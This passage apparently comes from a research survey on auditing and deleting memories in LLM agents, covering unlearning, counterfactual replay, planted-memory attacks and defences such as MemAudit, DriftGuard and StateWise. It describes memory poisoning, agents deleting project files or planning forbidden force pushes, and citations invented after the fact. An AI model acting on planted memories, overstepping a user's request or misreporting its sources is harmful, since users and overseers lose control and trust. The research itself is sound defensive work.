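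Those correct answers do not prove that the weights held the deleted questions. The original agent answered 91 percent of similar questions that it had never seen, so general medical knowledge was probably enough. The score of 73 percent may be too low for an agent that had never seen the deleted questions. Such an agent should do about as well on them as on other unseen questions, but this one scored almost 20 points lower.

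Wang and colleagues do offer some evidence that a low score is right. On another set of questions, they kept the original weights and rebuilt the memory without the deleted material. The resulting agent answered 72.0 percent of the deleted questions, compared with 88.3 percent after plain record deletion. If those figures are correct, they suggest that derived state or an outdated search index strongly influenced the answers. But the 72.0 percent is hard to reconcile with the 84.7 percent that the same model scored on that set with no memory, although the deleted questions could have been unusually difficult. The comparison is also labeled as covering 100 deletions, while its scores for the full method are identical to those reported elsewhere for 1,000.

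Training a model to match a random network may also hide content without erasing it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing an answer from removing the influence behind it. If the answer is only suppressed, someone may still be able to recover that influence. The survey adds that a change in the weights does not by itself establish removal. Wang and colleagues' main results also do not measure how often backflow occurs. In a short trial of storing, querying, deleting and probing, retrieval of the deleted records fell from 100 percent to zero. This confirms that the blocklist works but gives little evidence of what the agent might write back over months of use.

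### Agents trained on the cases they retrieve

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* provides better evidence than question-answering experiments because its agents carry out tasks. They do household tasks in ALFWorld and school science tasks in ScienceWorld, both of which are text simulators. The researchers divided the tasks into easy and hard ones and fine-tuned several models on successful records of the easy ones. They trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. Developers can remove everything the agent learned in fine-tuning by discarding the adapter, but they can't remove the effect of just one record this way.

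For easy tasks, the training set also served as the memory bank, so an agent could retrieve a record on which it had trained. Deleting that record from the bank would leave its effect on the adapter, and the ALFWorld results suggest that the deletion might accomplish little. Ministral 3-8B, fine-tuned without retrieved cases in its prompts, completed 98.6 percent of new easy tasks there with no memory and 97.3 percent with it. Because these were new tasks of familiar kinds, the agent was more likely using a general habit learned from many records than recalling any one of them. In ScienceWorld, the bank still helped, raising success from 38.8 to 54.1 percent.

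For hard tasks, the researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only the bank. The fine-tuning used no hard tasks, so the adapters held no content from these records. The table shows the percentage of hard ALFWorld tasks that Ministral completed.

| Contents of the bank | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without retrieval | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,805 expert records of hard tasks | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 |
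| 15 of those records | 36.1 | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| 61 failed first attempts | 0.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |

The bottom row shows what the models could do from their weights alone, with nothing to retrieve. Both fine-tuned agents completed about 31 percent of tasks of kinds they had never trained on, presumably because moving around a house and handling objects works much the same way in all of them. The original model completed none.

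The top row gives a measure of the interpretation rule. The two fine-tuned agents learned from the same easy tasks and searched the same bank, but only one had been trained with retrieved cases in its prompts, and it scored 23.5 points higher. The records in the row of failed attempts contained no solution, and only the agent trained with retrieval gained from them, with its success rate rising from 30.6 to 60.7 percent. Whether deleting a record of failure does any harm therefore depends on how the weights were trained to use such records.

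In the second row, removing more than 99 percent of the bank lowered the best agent's score by only about 8 points, because five examples of each kind of task were nearly enough. So deleting one record from the full bank would probably leave the overall success rate unchanged, even if it changed an occasional action.

How much the agent depended on its bank varied with the setting. In ScienceWorld, the agent trained with retrieval fell from 47.9 percent to 3.1 percent when its bank was empty. The agent trained without retrieval scored 14.6 percent. The first agent had become worse at acting without retrieval, as had the Go network that searched only a small fraction of its bank.

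A model's original training data may overlap with a bank of records even if nobody used those records in fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5-7B completed 29.9 percent of all ALFWorld tasks with no examples, compared with 5.2 percent for a closely related version. The researchers suspect that its training data included tasks from the benchmark, but they could not check. An overseer who deleted a case from an agent running on such a model would also be unable to check whether the training data included that case.

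On easy tasks, the researchers tested fine-tuned agents without a memory only if those agents had also trained without retrieval. Those tests show how well an agent does when the whole bank is gone, but not how much of its skill comes from any particular record, because all the fine-tuned agents had trained on the same records. To measure that, researchers could fine-tune one agent with a chosen group of records and another without it, then delete those records from the bank and test both agents. Any consistent difference between them would come from the records' effect on the weights. If both still took the action the overseer wanted to stop, the cause would be a habit, the interpretation rule or similar records left in the bank, and emptying the bank would help to tell these apart. The group would have to be fairly large, since one record among the 1,704 successful ones from easy ALFWorld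 tasks would probably have too small an effect to detect. The experiment would need only modest computing power, as each of the original training runs needed only one graphics processor.

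## Tests of tracing an action to a memory

When an agent's weights can supply the same action as its records, a list of the memories it retrieved doesn't explain what it did. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* grades the links in an agent's log by how they were established. The software that runs the agent can record directly that a step used a memory. Whether the step depended on that memory has to be inferred later, for instance by rerunning the step without it. The weakest links are the agent's own statements, such as citations. All seven memory systems in the survey's comparison give at least partial support for recording where memories come from and when the agent retrieves them. None fully handles conflicts between memories or checks a memory against its evidence. The survey also found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the logging systems it covers. Neither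 of the memory benchmarks it lists tests whether a memory was responsible for a later action.

### Measuring the effect of one memory

Counterfactual removal turns this question into a measurement. If an agent in situation q has a set of memories M, the effect of one memory m on an action a is

effect(m) = P(a | q, M) − P(a | q, M without m)

A positive effect means the memory made the action more likely, and zero means the agent would have taken the action just as often without it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the effect of a document on a model's output in the same way. In episodic control, researchers can calculate the result of removing a memory algebraically, but with a language model they have to run the agent again.

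The result of testing an agent without a memory m depends on how the auditor removes or edits m. The auditor can remove m from the prompt without replacing it, delete it from the bank and repeat the search, or rewrite it to take out a suspicious instruction. Only the second method shows what deleting the record would do, because the repeated search may return another memory in its place.

Removing memories one at a time can also give misleading results when several memories influence the same action. Suppose the delivery robot retrieves two memories, A and B, before it shoves a glass door. The table compares a robot that shoves if it has either memory with one that shoves only if it has both. A 1 means the robot shoves the door.

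| Memories in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of removing A alone** | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley share of A** | ½ | ½ |

If either of two memories, A or B, is enough to produce an action, removing one at a time shows no effect, as with the near-identical cases in the maze. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this problem. A memory's Shapley value is the average change in the result from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the memories. Here, whichever memory is added first gets all the credit, so A and B each get one half on average.

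An overseer can't tell from Shapley shares alone which memories to delete. Two memories get one half each if either could cause the shove by itself, and also if both are needed. Stopping the shove requires deleting both memories in the first case but only one in the second. Exact shares also take a lot of computation, because they require the result for every combination of memories, or 16 combinations for four memories and 1,024 for ten.

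Chance adds a further difficulty. Suppose the robot shoves the door in 14 of 20 runs with a memory and in 8 of 20 without it. The rate falls from 70 to 40 percent, so the estimated effect is 0.30. Its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = 0.15

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.01 to 0.59. After 40 runs, the auditor still can't tell whether the memory caused most of the shoving or hardly any. Halving the standard error would take 80 runs per condition.

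A single rerun is much weaker evidence. After the robot has shoved the door, one rerun without the memory will show no shove 60 percent of the time if these rates are correct. But if the memory has no effect and the robot shoves 70 percent of the time either way, the rerun will show no shove 30 percent of the time. An auditor who removed four irrelevant memories, one per rerun, would have a 76 percent chance of seeing the shove disappear at least once and blaming the wrong record.

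### Finding planted memories by replay

In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual removal to find memories that an attacker had planted. The attacker got harmful records stored through ordinary interactions with the agent and couldn't edit the memory bank directly. One agent answered multiple-choice questions, and another shopped on a simulated website. The auditing method had access to information about which runs had gone wrong, but not to labels for the planted memories.

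For each failure, the method removes one retrieved memory, reruns the agent and checks whether the harm disappears. A memory's replay score is the number of failures that its removal prevents. Because one memory can influence many failures, adding up the results across failures reduces the effect of chance. A separate score measures how strongly a memory contradicts similar memories in the bank. The method combines the two scores, giving replay 60 percent of the weight, and deletes the highest-ranked memories. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after deletion.

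| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Replay score only | Contradiction score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
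| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Deleting the same number of memories at random had almost no effect, so the method was finding memories that mattered. But the replay score is the only causal evidence here, and when it was used alone, 28 to 48 percent of attacks still succeeded. On the shopping task, it did no better than looking for contradictions.

The near-perfect results in the last column also depend on how the two scores are weighted. Tan and colleagues tried three other weights, and 19 to 43 percent of attacks still succeeded with them. They don't describe choosing the 60 percent weight on separate attacks, so it may work less well on new ones. They report how often attacks succeeded after deletion but not how many of the deleted memories were planted, so the method could have removed many harmless records as well.

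The method failed when planted memories were common. When a quarter of the question-answering bank was planted, 40 to 70 percent of attacks succeeded after the audit, only slightly fewer than before it. On the shopping task, 80 to 87 percent succeeded when 24 percent of the bank was planted. This is the robot's redundancy problem on a larger scale. The contradiction score also fails, because the planted memories agree with one another. Tan and colleagues suggest that restoring an earlier version of the whole bank may work better in such cases.

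Someone has to notice a failure before it can be audited, and the audit then takes one rerun for every retrieved memory. The question-answering agent retrieved five memories at a time, and a single shopping run could take 15 steps. The auditor also needs a way to replay the agent and a record of what it retrieved, or at least a way to repeat the search.

### Predicting what a replay would show

Replaying every decision would make an agent too slow for live use, so Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, ran the replays in advance and trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict their results. To illustrate why an auditor can't simply read the memories, they describe an agent that books flights. One of its memories looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine but contains false payment details. Only changing the second memory prevents the harm.

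To create the training labels, the researchers restored the agent to the moment before an action and let it continue twice, once with the original memories and once with one of them rewritten to remove any suspected harmful instruction. They then checked whether the next action changed, whether an attack stopped succeeding, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. They repeated each comparison three times and took a majority vote.

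The vote reduces false alarms from chance, but it can also miss a memory with a moderate effect. Suppose again that a memory raises the robot's rate of shoving from 40 to 70 percent. If all the runs are independent, the robot will shove with the memory and not without it in 42 percent of pairs. The chance of that happening in at least two of three pairs is only 38 percent. Pan and colleagues used the same random seed for both runs in a pair, which may help, though they note that some variation remains. Using three replays instead of one slightly improved the trained model's predictions, but using more than three didn't improve them further.

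The trained model was tested on three sets of planted memories with three agents. At a setting that flagged 10 percent of harmless memories, it found 48 to 73 percent of the memories that the replays had marked. Claude Opus 5, given a few worked examples, found 33 to 56 percent.

Even so, most flags can be wrong, because few memories have a harmful effect. In the hardest set, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, only about 4 percent did. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, the model would flag about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and about 96 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a filter that rewrites suspicious memories, but an overseer who deleted every flagged memory would lose mostly harmless ones.

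When used as a live filter, the system reduced the attack success rate from 20–77 percent to 3–6 percent. It added 1.52 seconds per task, while direct replay took roughly 20 times as long. The drop shows that rewriting flagged memories protects the agent, but not that each rewritten memory caused an attack.

The agent's situation mattered as much as the memory's text. In one test, scrambling the record of what the agent had done so far lowered average precision, a measure on which 1 is perfect, from 0.61 to 0.39. A memory that causes harm in one task may therefore be harmless or useful in another, and deleting it affects both tasks. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories.

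*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to lessons that an agent writes after reviewing its past attempts. A harmful lesson could remain after the case it was derived from is deleted. In the paper's example, an agent's memory contains an unverified claim that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. The agent turns this into a general lesson and later deletes project files when a user asks it to remove only temporary ones.

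The researchers again compared runs that used the original lesson with runs that used a neutralized version, starting both from the same saved point. They labeled separately whether the lesson enabled an attack and whether it made a legitimate task fail, and left a label blank if the outcome was unclear. The trained predictor takes as input the lesson and a graph of the actions, observations and files connected to it.

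When the predictor wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless lessons, it found 69 to 76 percent of the risky ones. Its average precision was between 0.64 and 0.71, and shuffling the graph's links to past events lowered it by about 0.05. Knowing where a lesson came from therefore helped, but the predictor could identify many risky lessons without the correct links.

In live tests, Chen and colleagues had a language model repair flagged lessons and checked them again before the agent used them. Between 9 and 27 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 45 to 72 percent without a defense. The checks and repairs added an average of 9.69 seconds per task, though this varied widely. The defense covers only lessons that the agent explicitly retrieves, not those that enter the prompt another way.

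### Asking the agent what it used

If an agent could reliably name the memory that caused an action, most of these reruns would be unnecessary. The closest evidence comes from language models that cite documents to support their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally affected the statement. A document can fully support a statement without having affected it, because the model may have written the statement from its weights and then looked for a document to cite. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats an earlier estimate that up to 57 percent of citations arise this way.

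In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a more controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model answered questions using five passages and cited one after each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

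The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other developers trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about the same or slightly worse. The comparison could detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of training.

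Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need an unedited control. In another version, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time with the added words, and every time without them. Without the control, the high rate could be mistaken for an effect of the added words, when it came entirely from how the researchers had chosen the passage.

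The main test shows that the model sometimes cites a passage because its words match the answer, not because the answer came from it. The test can't show how many of the other citations are faithful, because the researchers never removed the passage that the model originally cited. Even when the citation didn't change, the answer could have come from the model's weights. The test also used factual questions, and an agent might be better or worse at explaining which past case led to an action. OpenAI warns users that the sources ChatGPT lists under a personalized response "may not show every factor" behind it.

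### Ordinary mistakes

Planted memories are an unusually favorable test for tracing. Researchers know which records are bad, and the attacker designed those records to cause a particular action that a program can recognize. When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, nobody has a list of the true causes. Several memories may each have contributed a little, or the agent may have misapplied an accurate one. The mistake may also come from the model's weights.

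Ordinary memories can have much weaker effects than planted ones. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that changing the detailed records of agents' past attempts reduced performance considerably, but changing or removing condensed lessons often made little difference. This is consistent with the results with harmful lessons, since useful advice may only repeat what the model would have done anyway, while a planted instruction directs it to do something else.

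Weak effects take many runs to detect. If a memory raises the rate of a mistake from 40 to 50 percent, an auditor would need nearly 400 runs with it and 400 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Few auditors could do that many runs for every memory behind a single bad decision.

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that mislead an agent without any attack. For example, an agent that learned to drive in the United States might apply what it remembers on British roads. The method keeps the memories fixed, changes the situation, and measures how the model's internal activity shifts before it answers. Given one misleading and one reliable set of memories, it ranked the misleading set as more suspect between 76 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the type of error. Checking only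 the answers often missed the problem. But the method needs access to the model's internal activity, and it judges a set of memories as a whole, so an overseer still would not know which record to delete.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests individual memories before the agent stores them. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant suitable for a vegetarian colleague. The assistant wrongly records that the user is a vegetarian, and weeks later it refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's birthday.

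For each proposed memory, their method generates three future requests: one the memory should help with, one unrelated to it, and one that changes a detail, such as the person or the date, so that applying the memory could cause a mistake. A language model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge compares the answers without being told which is which, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference. The method then adds up the benefits and harms to decide whether to store the memory. This takes six answers per memory, plus the judging.

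The researchers tested the method on 1,079 proposed memories that people had marked as worth storing or not. It made the right choice 75.2 percent of the time, only slightly better than storing everything, which would be right 72.2 percent of the time because people wanted to keep most of the memories. Averaging its accuracy on wanted and unwanted memories gives 64.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for storing everything. These figures imply that it rejected about 118 of the 300 unwanted memories and about 86 of the 779 wanted ones.

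The labels record what people wanted an assistant to remember, not which memories had caused mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write the conversations behind the memories, guided by the labels. Their results therefore show that comparing answers with and without a memory can catch some ordinary errors before they enter the bank, but not how often the same comparison would identify the memory responsible for a mistake an agent has already made.

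## Trials of deleting experiences to improve agents

Tracing one ordinary mistake to one stored case can take hundreds of reruns. It takes less computation to score each case by how well the agent does on tasks where it retrieves that case, then delete the low-scoring cases. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this with three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Most of their runs used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is much less capable than current ones.

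One agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions from clinicians about hospital records, retrieving four past cases for each. Another planned a car's path over the next few seconds in 2,000 recorded traffic situations, using one past case each time. The third read statistics about network traffic and chose one of 34 labels, most of them types of attack. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three past cases for each.

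### Choosing what to store

Before deleting anything, Xiong and colleagues tested four policies for adding cases: store nothing new, store every attempt, store only attempts approved by a coarse judge, or store only attempts approved by a strict judge. The coarse judge relied on a language model's opinion, which for the medical agent was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict judge stood in for a human reviewer by comparing each attempt with the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

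| What the agent stored | Medical queries | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts the coarse judge approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts the strict judge approved | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

When the medical agent stored every case, it accumulated more than 2,400 but performed worse than it had with its original 100. The strict judge produced a bank less than half the size of the full one and tripled the agent's accuracy.

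### Why bad cases spread

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They found that input similarity and output similarity rose together as the banks grew.

That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar questions usually have similar answers. For the driving agent, their appendix also describes comparing the planned path with the correct one instead of the stored one, which would measure accuracy. Two experiments with this agent are more convincing. In one, the researchers kept the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's past plans with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. In the other, they added random errors to the original cases, and performance fell quickly even though the agent stored nothing new.

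A copied error can enter the bank as a new case, which the agent may copy again. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. When the driving agent stored every attempt, or only those the coarse judge approved, it fell further and further behind the version with corrected cases. When it stored only those the strict judge approved, it gradually caught up.

A more recent robot system sometimes copied movements from its memory almost exactly. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that the robot failed in 93 of 510 test episodes. In 41 of those failures, at least a quarter of the points it moved through were within a centimeter of coordinates in its memory. But when the task was to tighten a nut, the robot reused stored coordinates just as heavily in its 14 successes as in its six failures. The fact that an agent copied a record therefore doesn't show that the record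 is bad.

Errors can also spread through general rules that agents write from their cases. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a loop in which a faulty rule shapes new attempts, the agent stores those attempts, and it later infers the same rule from them, even if someone has deleted the original. The evidence is an association between earlier and later flawed rules, which doesn't establish that the earlier ones caused the later ones. A separate test compared storing such rules with discarding them after each task. Discarding them gave higher success rates in all four settings. The largest difference was 54.7 percent with discarding versus 26.7 percent with storing, and the smallest was 96.0 versus 92.7 percent. The test discarded good rules along with bad ones, so it can't show the effect of deleting a single faulty rule.

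### Three rules for deletion

Xiong and colleagues' first deletion rule removes cases that the agent rarely uses. If fₜ(i) is the number of times the agent has retrieved case i by time t, and t′ is an earlier time, the rule deletes the case when

fₜ(i) − fₜ′(i) ≤ α

For the medical agent, the interval was 200 tasks and α was 0, so a case could be deleted only if the agent had not retrieved it in that time. For the other two agents, the interval was 300 tasks and α was 1.

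The second rule removes cases that have served badly. It deletes a case when

fₜ(i) > n and (1 / fₜ(i)) · Σ Φ(qₘ, eₘ) ≤ β

Here the sum runs over the tasks for which the agent retrieved the case, and Φ is the judge's score for the agent's attempt eₘ at task qₘ. The researchers required about five retrievals before a case could be deleted. With the strict judge, the rule deleted a case from the medical agent's memory if at most 70 percent of the attempts that used it succeeded. The threshold for intrusion detection was 50 percent. For driving, the rule deleted a case if the average error of the paths planned with it was too large.

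The third rule combines the other two. The published formula multiplies the two tests, which would delete only cases that fail both. But the combined rule left fewer medical cases than either rule alone, so the researchers apparently deleted cases that failed either test.

| Judge and cases deleted | Medical queries | Driving | Intrusion detection | Medical cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, none | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 | 1,881 |
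| Coarse, rarely used | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 | 379 |
| Coarse, served badly | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 1,818 |
| Coarse, combined | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 | 377 |
| Strict, none | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1,012 |
| Strict, rarely used | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 302 |
| Strict, served badly | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 784 |
| Strict, combined | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 | 248 |

Deleting rarely used cases shrank the banks by 60 to 85 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. This saves space but has little to do with correcting behavior.

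Deleting cases that had led to poor results helped when the judge was strict. The medical agent answered about 90 more questions correctly, and the intrusion agent identified about 52 more samples. The driving agent gained 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. With the coarse judge, the same deletion rule caused about 91 more errors in intrusion detection. Choosing which cases to store mostly had larger effects than deletion. It had raised the medical agent's accuracy from 13.0 to 38.9 percent before any cases were deleted.

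### Deletion is only as good as the judge

Because the rule relies on the judge's scores, the judge's mistakes can make it delete a good case and keep a bad one. Suppose the rule deletes cases that score below 50 percent, and the agent uses two cases ten times each. With the first case, the agent gives six correct answers, but the judge wrongly rejects two of them, so the case scores 40 percent and the rule deletes it. With the second, the agent gives three correct answers, but the judge also accepts four wrong ones, so the case scores 70 percent and stays.

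In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the coarse judge also decided which new attempts to store, so its errors affected both additions and deletions. The intrusion agent ended with 1,115 cases under the rule that deletes cases for bad service and 1,083 without deletion, so its lower accuracy didn't come from having too few cases. More likely, the rule removed useful cases while the judge admitted worse ones.

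The rule can identify the wrong case as bad even if the judge makes no mistakes. The medical agent retrieved four cases at a time, and all four got the same score for the resulting attempt. A good case can have a poor record if it often appears beside a bad one or resembles unusually hard questions.

The successful deletions must also have removed mostly correct cases, because under the strict judge the medical agent stored a new attempt only if it contained the correct answer. Xiong and colleagues argue that the deleted cases were poor examples that looked relevant but gave the agent little to follow. They found that the agent's outputs resembled deleted cases less than retained ones, even when the inputs were equally similar. The deletion rule could partly produce this pattern, because it selects cases that preceded failures, and a wrong answer will usually differ from a correct stored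 one.

A case's usefulness also depends on the agent's current task. When the researchers grouped the tasks by kind and ran the groups in sequence, the medical agent did better with the combined rule than with the rule that deletes cases only for bad scores. A case from an earlier group can go unused without ever getting a bad score, so a rule based only on bad scores would keep it.

These experiments measured average performance across all tasks, not whether a particular error disappeared after a deletion or came back later. An automatic rule chose the deletions, whereas an overseer would start from one bad decision and look for the case responsible. The results support pruning a memory bank when reliable feedback is available, but they provide little evidence about correcting a specific behavior.

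### Choosing better cases without deleting any

An agent can also leave a bad case in its bank and learn not to retrieve it. The agent built by Zhou and colleagues, which carries out research on the web, keeps its failures as well as its successes and has no deletion step. In the version with a trained case selector, the selector estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it sees case c. After each attempt, training reduces the loss

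L = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent then retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. Unlike deletion, this can exclude a case from one kind of task while keeping it for another.

The measured benefit of the trained selector was small. After five rounds of learning on a set of research questions, the agent scored 85.44 with the selector, 84.85 when it retrieved the most similar cases, and 84.47 with no cases. The version without cases had improved from 78.65 in the first round, so most of the progress came from something other than the cases. A different test on the same questions showed a larger benefit from cases. The agent's F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 59.9 with no cases to 64.5 with four, then fell to 63.9 with 32.

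Deleting a case wouldn't undo what the selector learned from it, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the selector learned to avoid a particular harmful case.

### Changing a single record

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the overseer's problem by changing one record at a time. Its coding agents keep notes about a project from one task to the next. In one example, an outdated note describes a branch of the code as unprotected, so the agent plans a force push, which would overwrite the branch's shared history and is forbidden on protected branches. Most of these notes aren't stored cases in the strict sense, because they state facts about a project, but an agent can act on them in the same way.

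The researchers prepared 150 tasks, 125 that required the agent to act and 25 in which the right response was to stop. They ran each task with a correct record, with a corrupted version of it, and with that record removed, keeping everything else the same. They also tested their own system, StateWise, which starts from the corrupted record. StateWise finds records that change the planned action, checks them against the project or asks the developer, and writes a correction to memory.

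| Target record | Correct outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the corrupted record cut the number of tasks with an unsafe action from 64 to 14, which is good evidence that deleting one record can prevent a specific kind of harm. But correct outcomes rose only from 58 to 68, because the agent had lost information it needed. Telling the agent to look up the current state of the project was not enough either. On a similar set of tasks with corrupted records, agents with that instruction achieved correct outcomes in 42.0 percent of tasks and still took unsafe actions in 15.3 percent.

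The gap between 45.3 and 80.7 percent is the fairest measure of what a correct record adds. StateWise scores higher partly because it also has the agent plan again and checks the new action before allowing it.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether the repair lasted. They ran 32 sequences of four related tasks and, between tasks, cleared everything except the memory. Agents whose memory was repaired during the first task got 92.7 percent of the later tasks right, about the same as agents that had a correct record from the start. Agents with the corrupted record got 1.0 percent right, and agents with no memory got none right.

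All these tasks depended on the target record, so the results don't show whether a repair changes the agent's behavior elsewhere. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a test design that covers changes to both relevant and unrelated records. If the only record of where a person lives is deleted, the agent should have no answer when asked for it. If an unrelated record is altered, the agent's answer should stay the same.

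### Records that become wrong later

A record can be accurate when the agent writes it and become misleading because something else changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, give the example of an assistant that publishes software. It checks a library and records that it passed. The library depends on another component, which is signed with a digital key. Weeks later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The library would now fail the check, but it is still recorded as having passed, and the key doesn't appear in that record. Deleting the key's record wouldn't help, because the misleading record is the one about the library.

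Wang and colleagues simulated 60 long histories of this kind. An agent that stored only separate facts published 62 percent of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. The rate was 55 percent when the failure was one step away and 71 percent when it was three or more steps away. In most cases, the agent's search hadn't returned any record of the failure.

Tether adds a small provenance graph to the agent's memory. When the agent records that an item passed a check, it also records which items that result depends on. Before showing the result again, the system follows those links through the entire memory. If it finds a failure or a newer version of a linked item, it marks the result as unsettled, and the agent usually repeats the check. The original record stays in memory.

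With Tether, the agent published 4 (0.3 percent) of the 1,364 items with failures upstream, compared with 844 with the simple memory. It made 2.54 checks per request, while an agent that checked everything made 4.05. Discarding every earlier result after any failure was equally safe for these items but required 32 percent more checks than Tether.

In this study, Tether also withdrew 9.6 percent of the passing results that were still valid, in each case because a newer version of something existed. These withdrawals led to extra checks, but the agent almost never held back an item that it should have published.

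The method works only if the agent records the links. In one variation, the user described the dependencies in one conversation and the agent checked the items in another. The rate of bad publications rose to 9.4 percent when the description came before the check and to 22.1 percent when it came after. Nearly all of these errors involved a missing link. A weaker language model, which also missed some of the failures that users mentioned, published 30 percent of the affected items even in the standard setting. Outside the simulation, an overseer often couldn't tell which links were missing.

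### Deleting a failure or labeling it

An overseer who finds a bad case can delete it or keep it with a note that it failed. Xiong and colleagues found that storing failures alongside successes hurt two of their three agents. But their agents stored tasks and attempts without outcomes, so a failed attempt looked like any other example to follow. A note that the attempt failed would have given the agents information they lacked, so the results don't show that deleting failures is better than labeling them.

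Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested several ways of presenting a mistake. They paused agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. Then they edited the record of each agent's actions, left the wrong value in the plan, and let another model continue. They measured the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that ended up correct.

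| Edit to the history | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| Added a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Added a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewrote the error as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history also contained the correct value, but it made the entry look finished when it wasn't. The note worked better, mostly because it gave the correct value. In a further test, a note with only that value produced most of the improvement, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. Marking a case as a failure may therefore do little unless the overseer adds what the agent should have done.

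This experiment edited the history of one unfinished task rather than a bank of past cases, and it did not test simply deleting the error. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Gumaan that did, using much smaller models. In that study, agents that retried without the failed step in their history repeated the failed action more often than agents that could see it, and they were no more successful overall.

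Accidentally losing a record of failure can have the same effect as deleting it. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that rewrite their memory at every step. Feedback from a rejected action was still in memory in 25.6 percent of runs after two steps and in 0.8 percent after five. Without that feedback, an agent can try the same invalid action again.

Failures can also teach an agent things that successes don't. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. But when the lessons came without the evidence behind them, those from failed runs caused the most regressions, at 9.3 and 9.4 percent on the two sets of tasks. An agent can easily misjudge why a run failed, and keeping the original case lets it check the lesson.

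Labeling cases as successes or failures depends on a judge, just as deleting them does. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes an agent that learns from both but relies on a language model to tell them apart. A wrong label could lead the agent to treat a good case as a mistake to avoid. The agent must also know how to use failed cases. In the earlier household experiments, failed attempts helped only the model that had trained with retrieved cases in its prompts.

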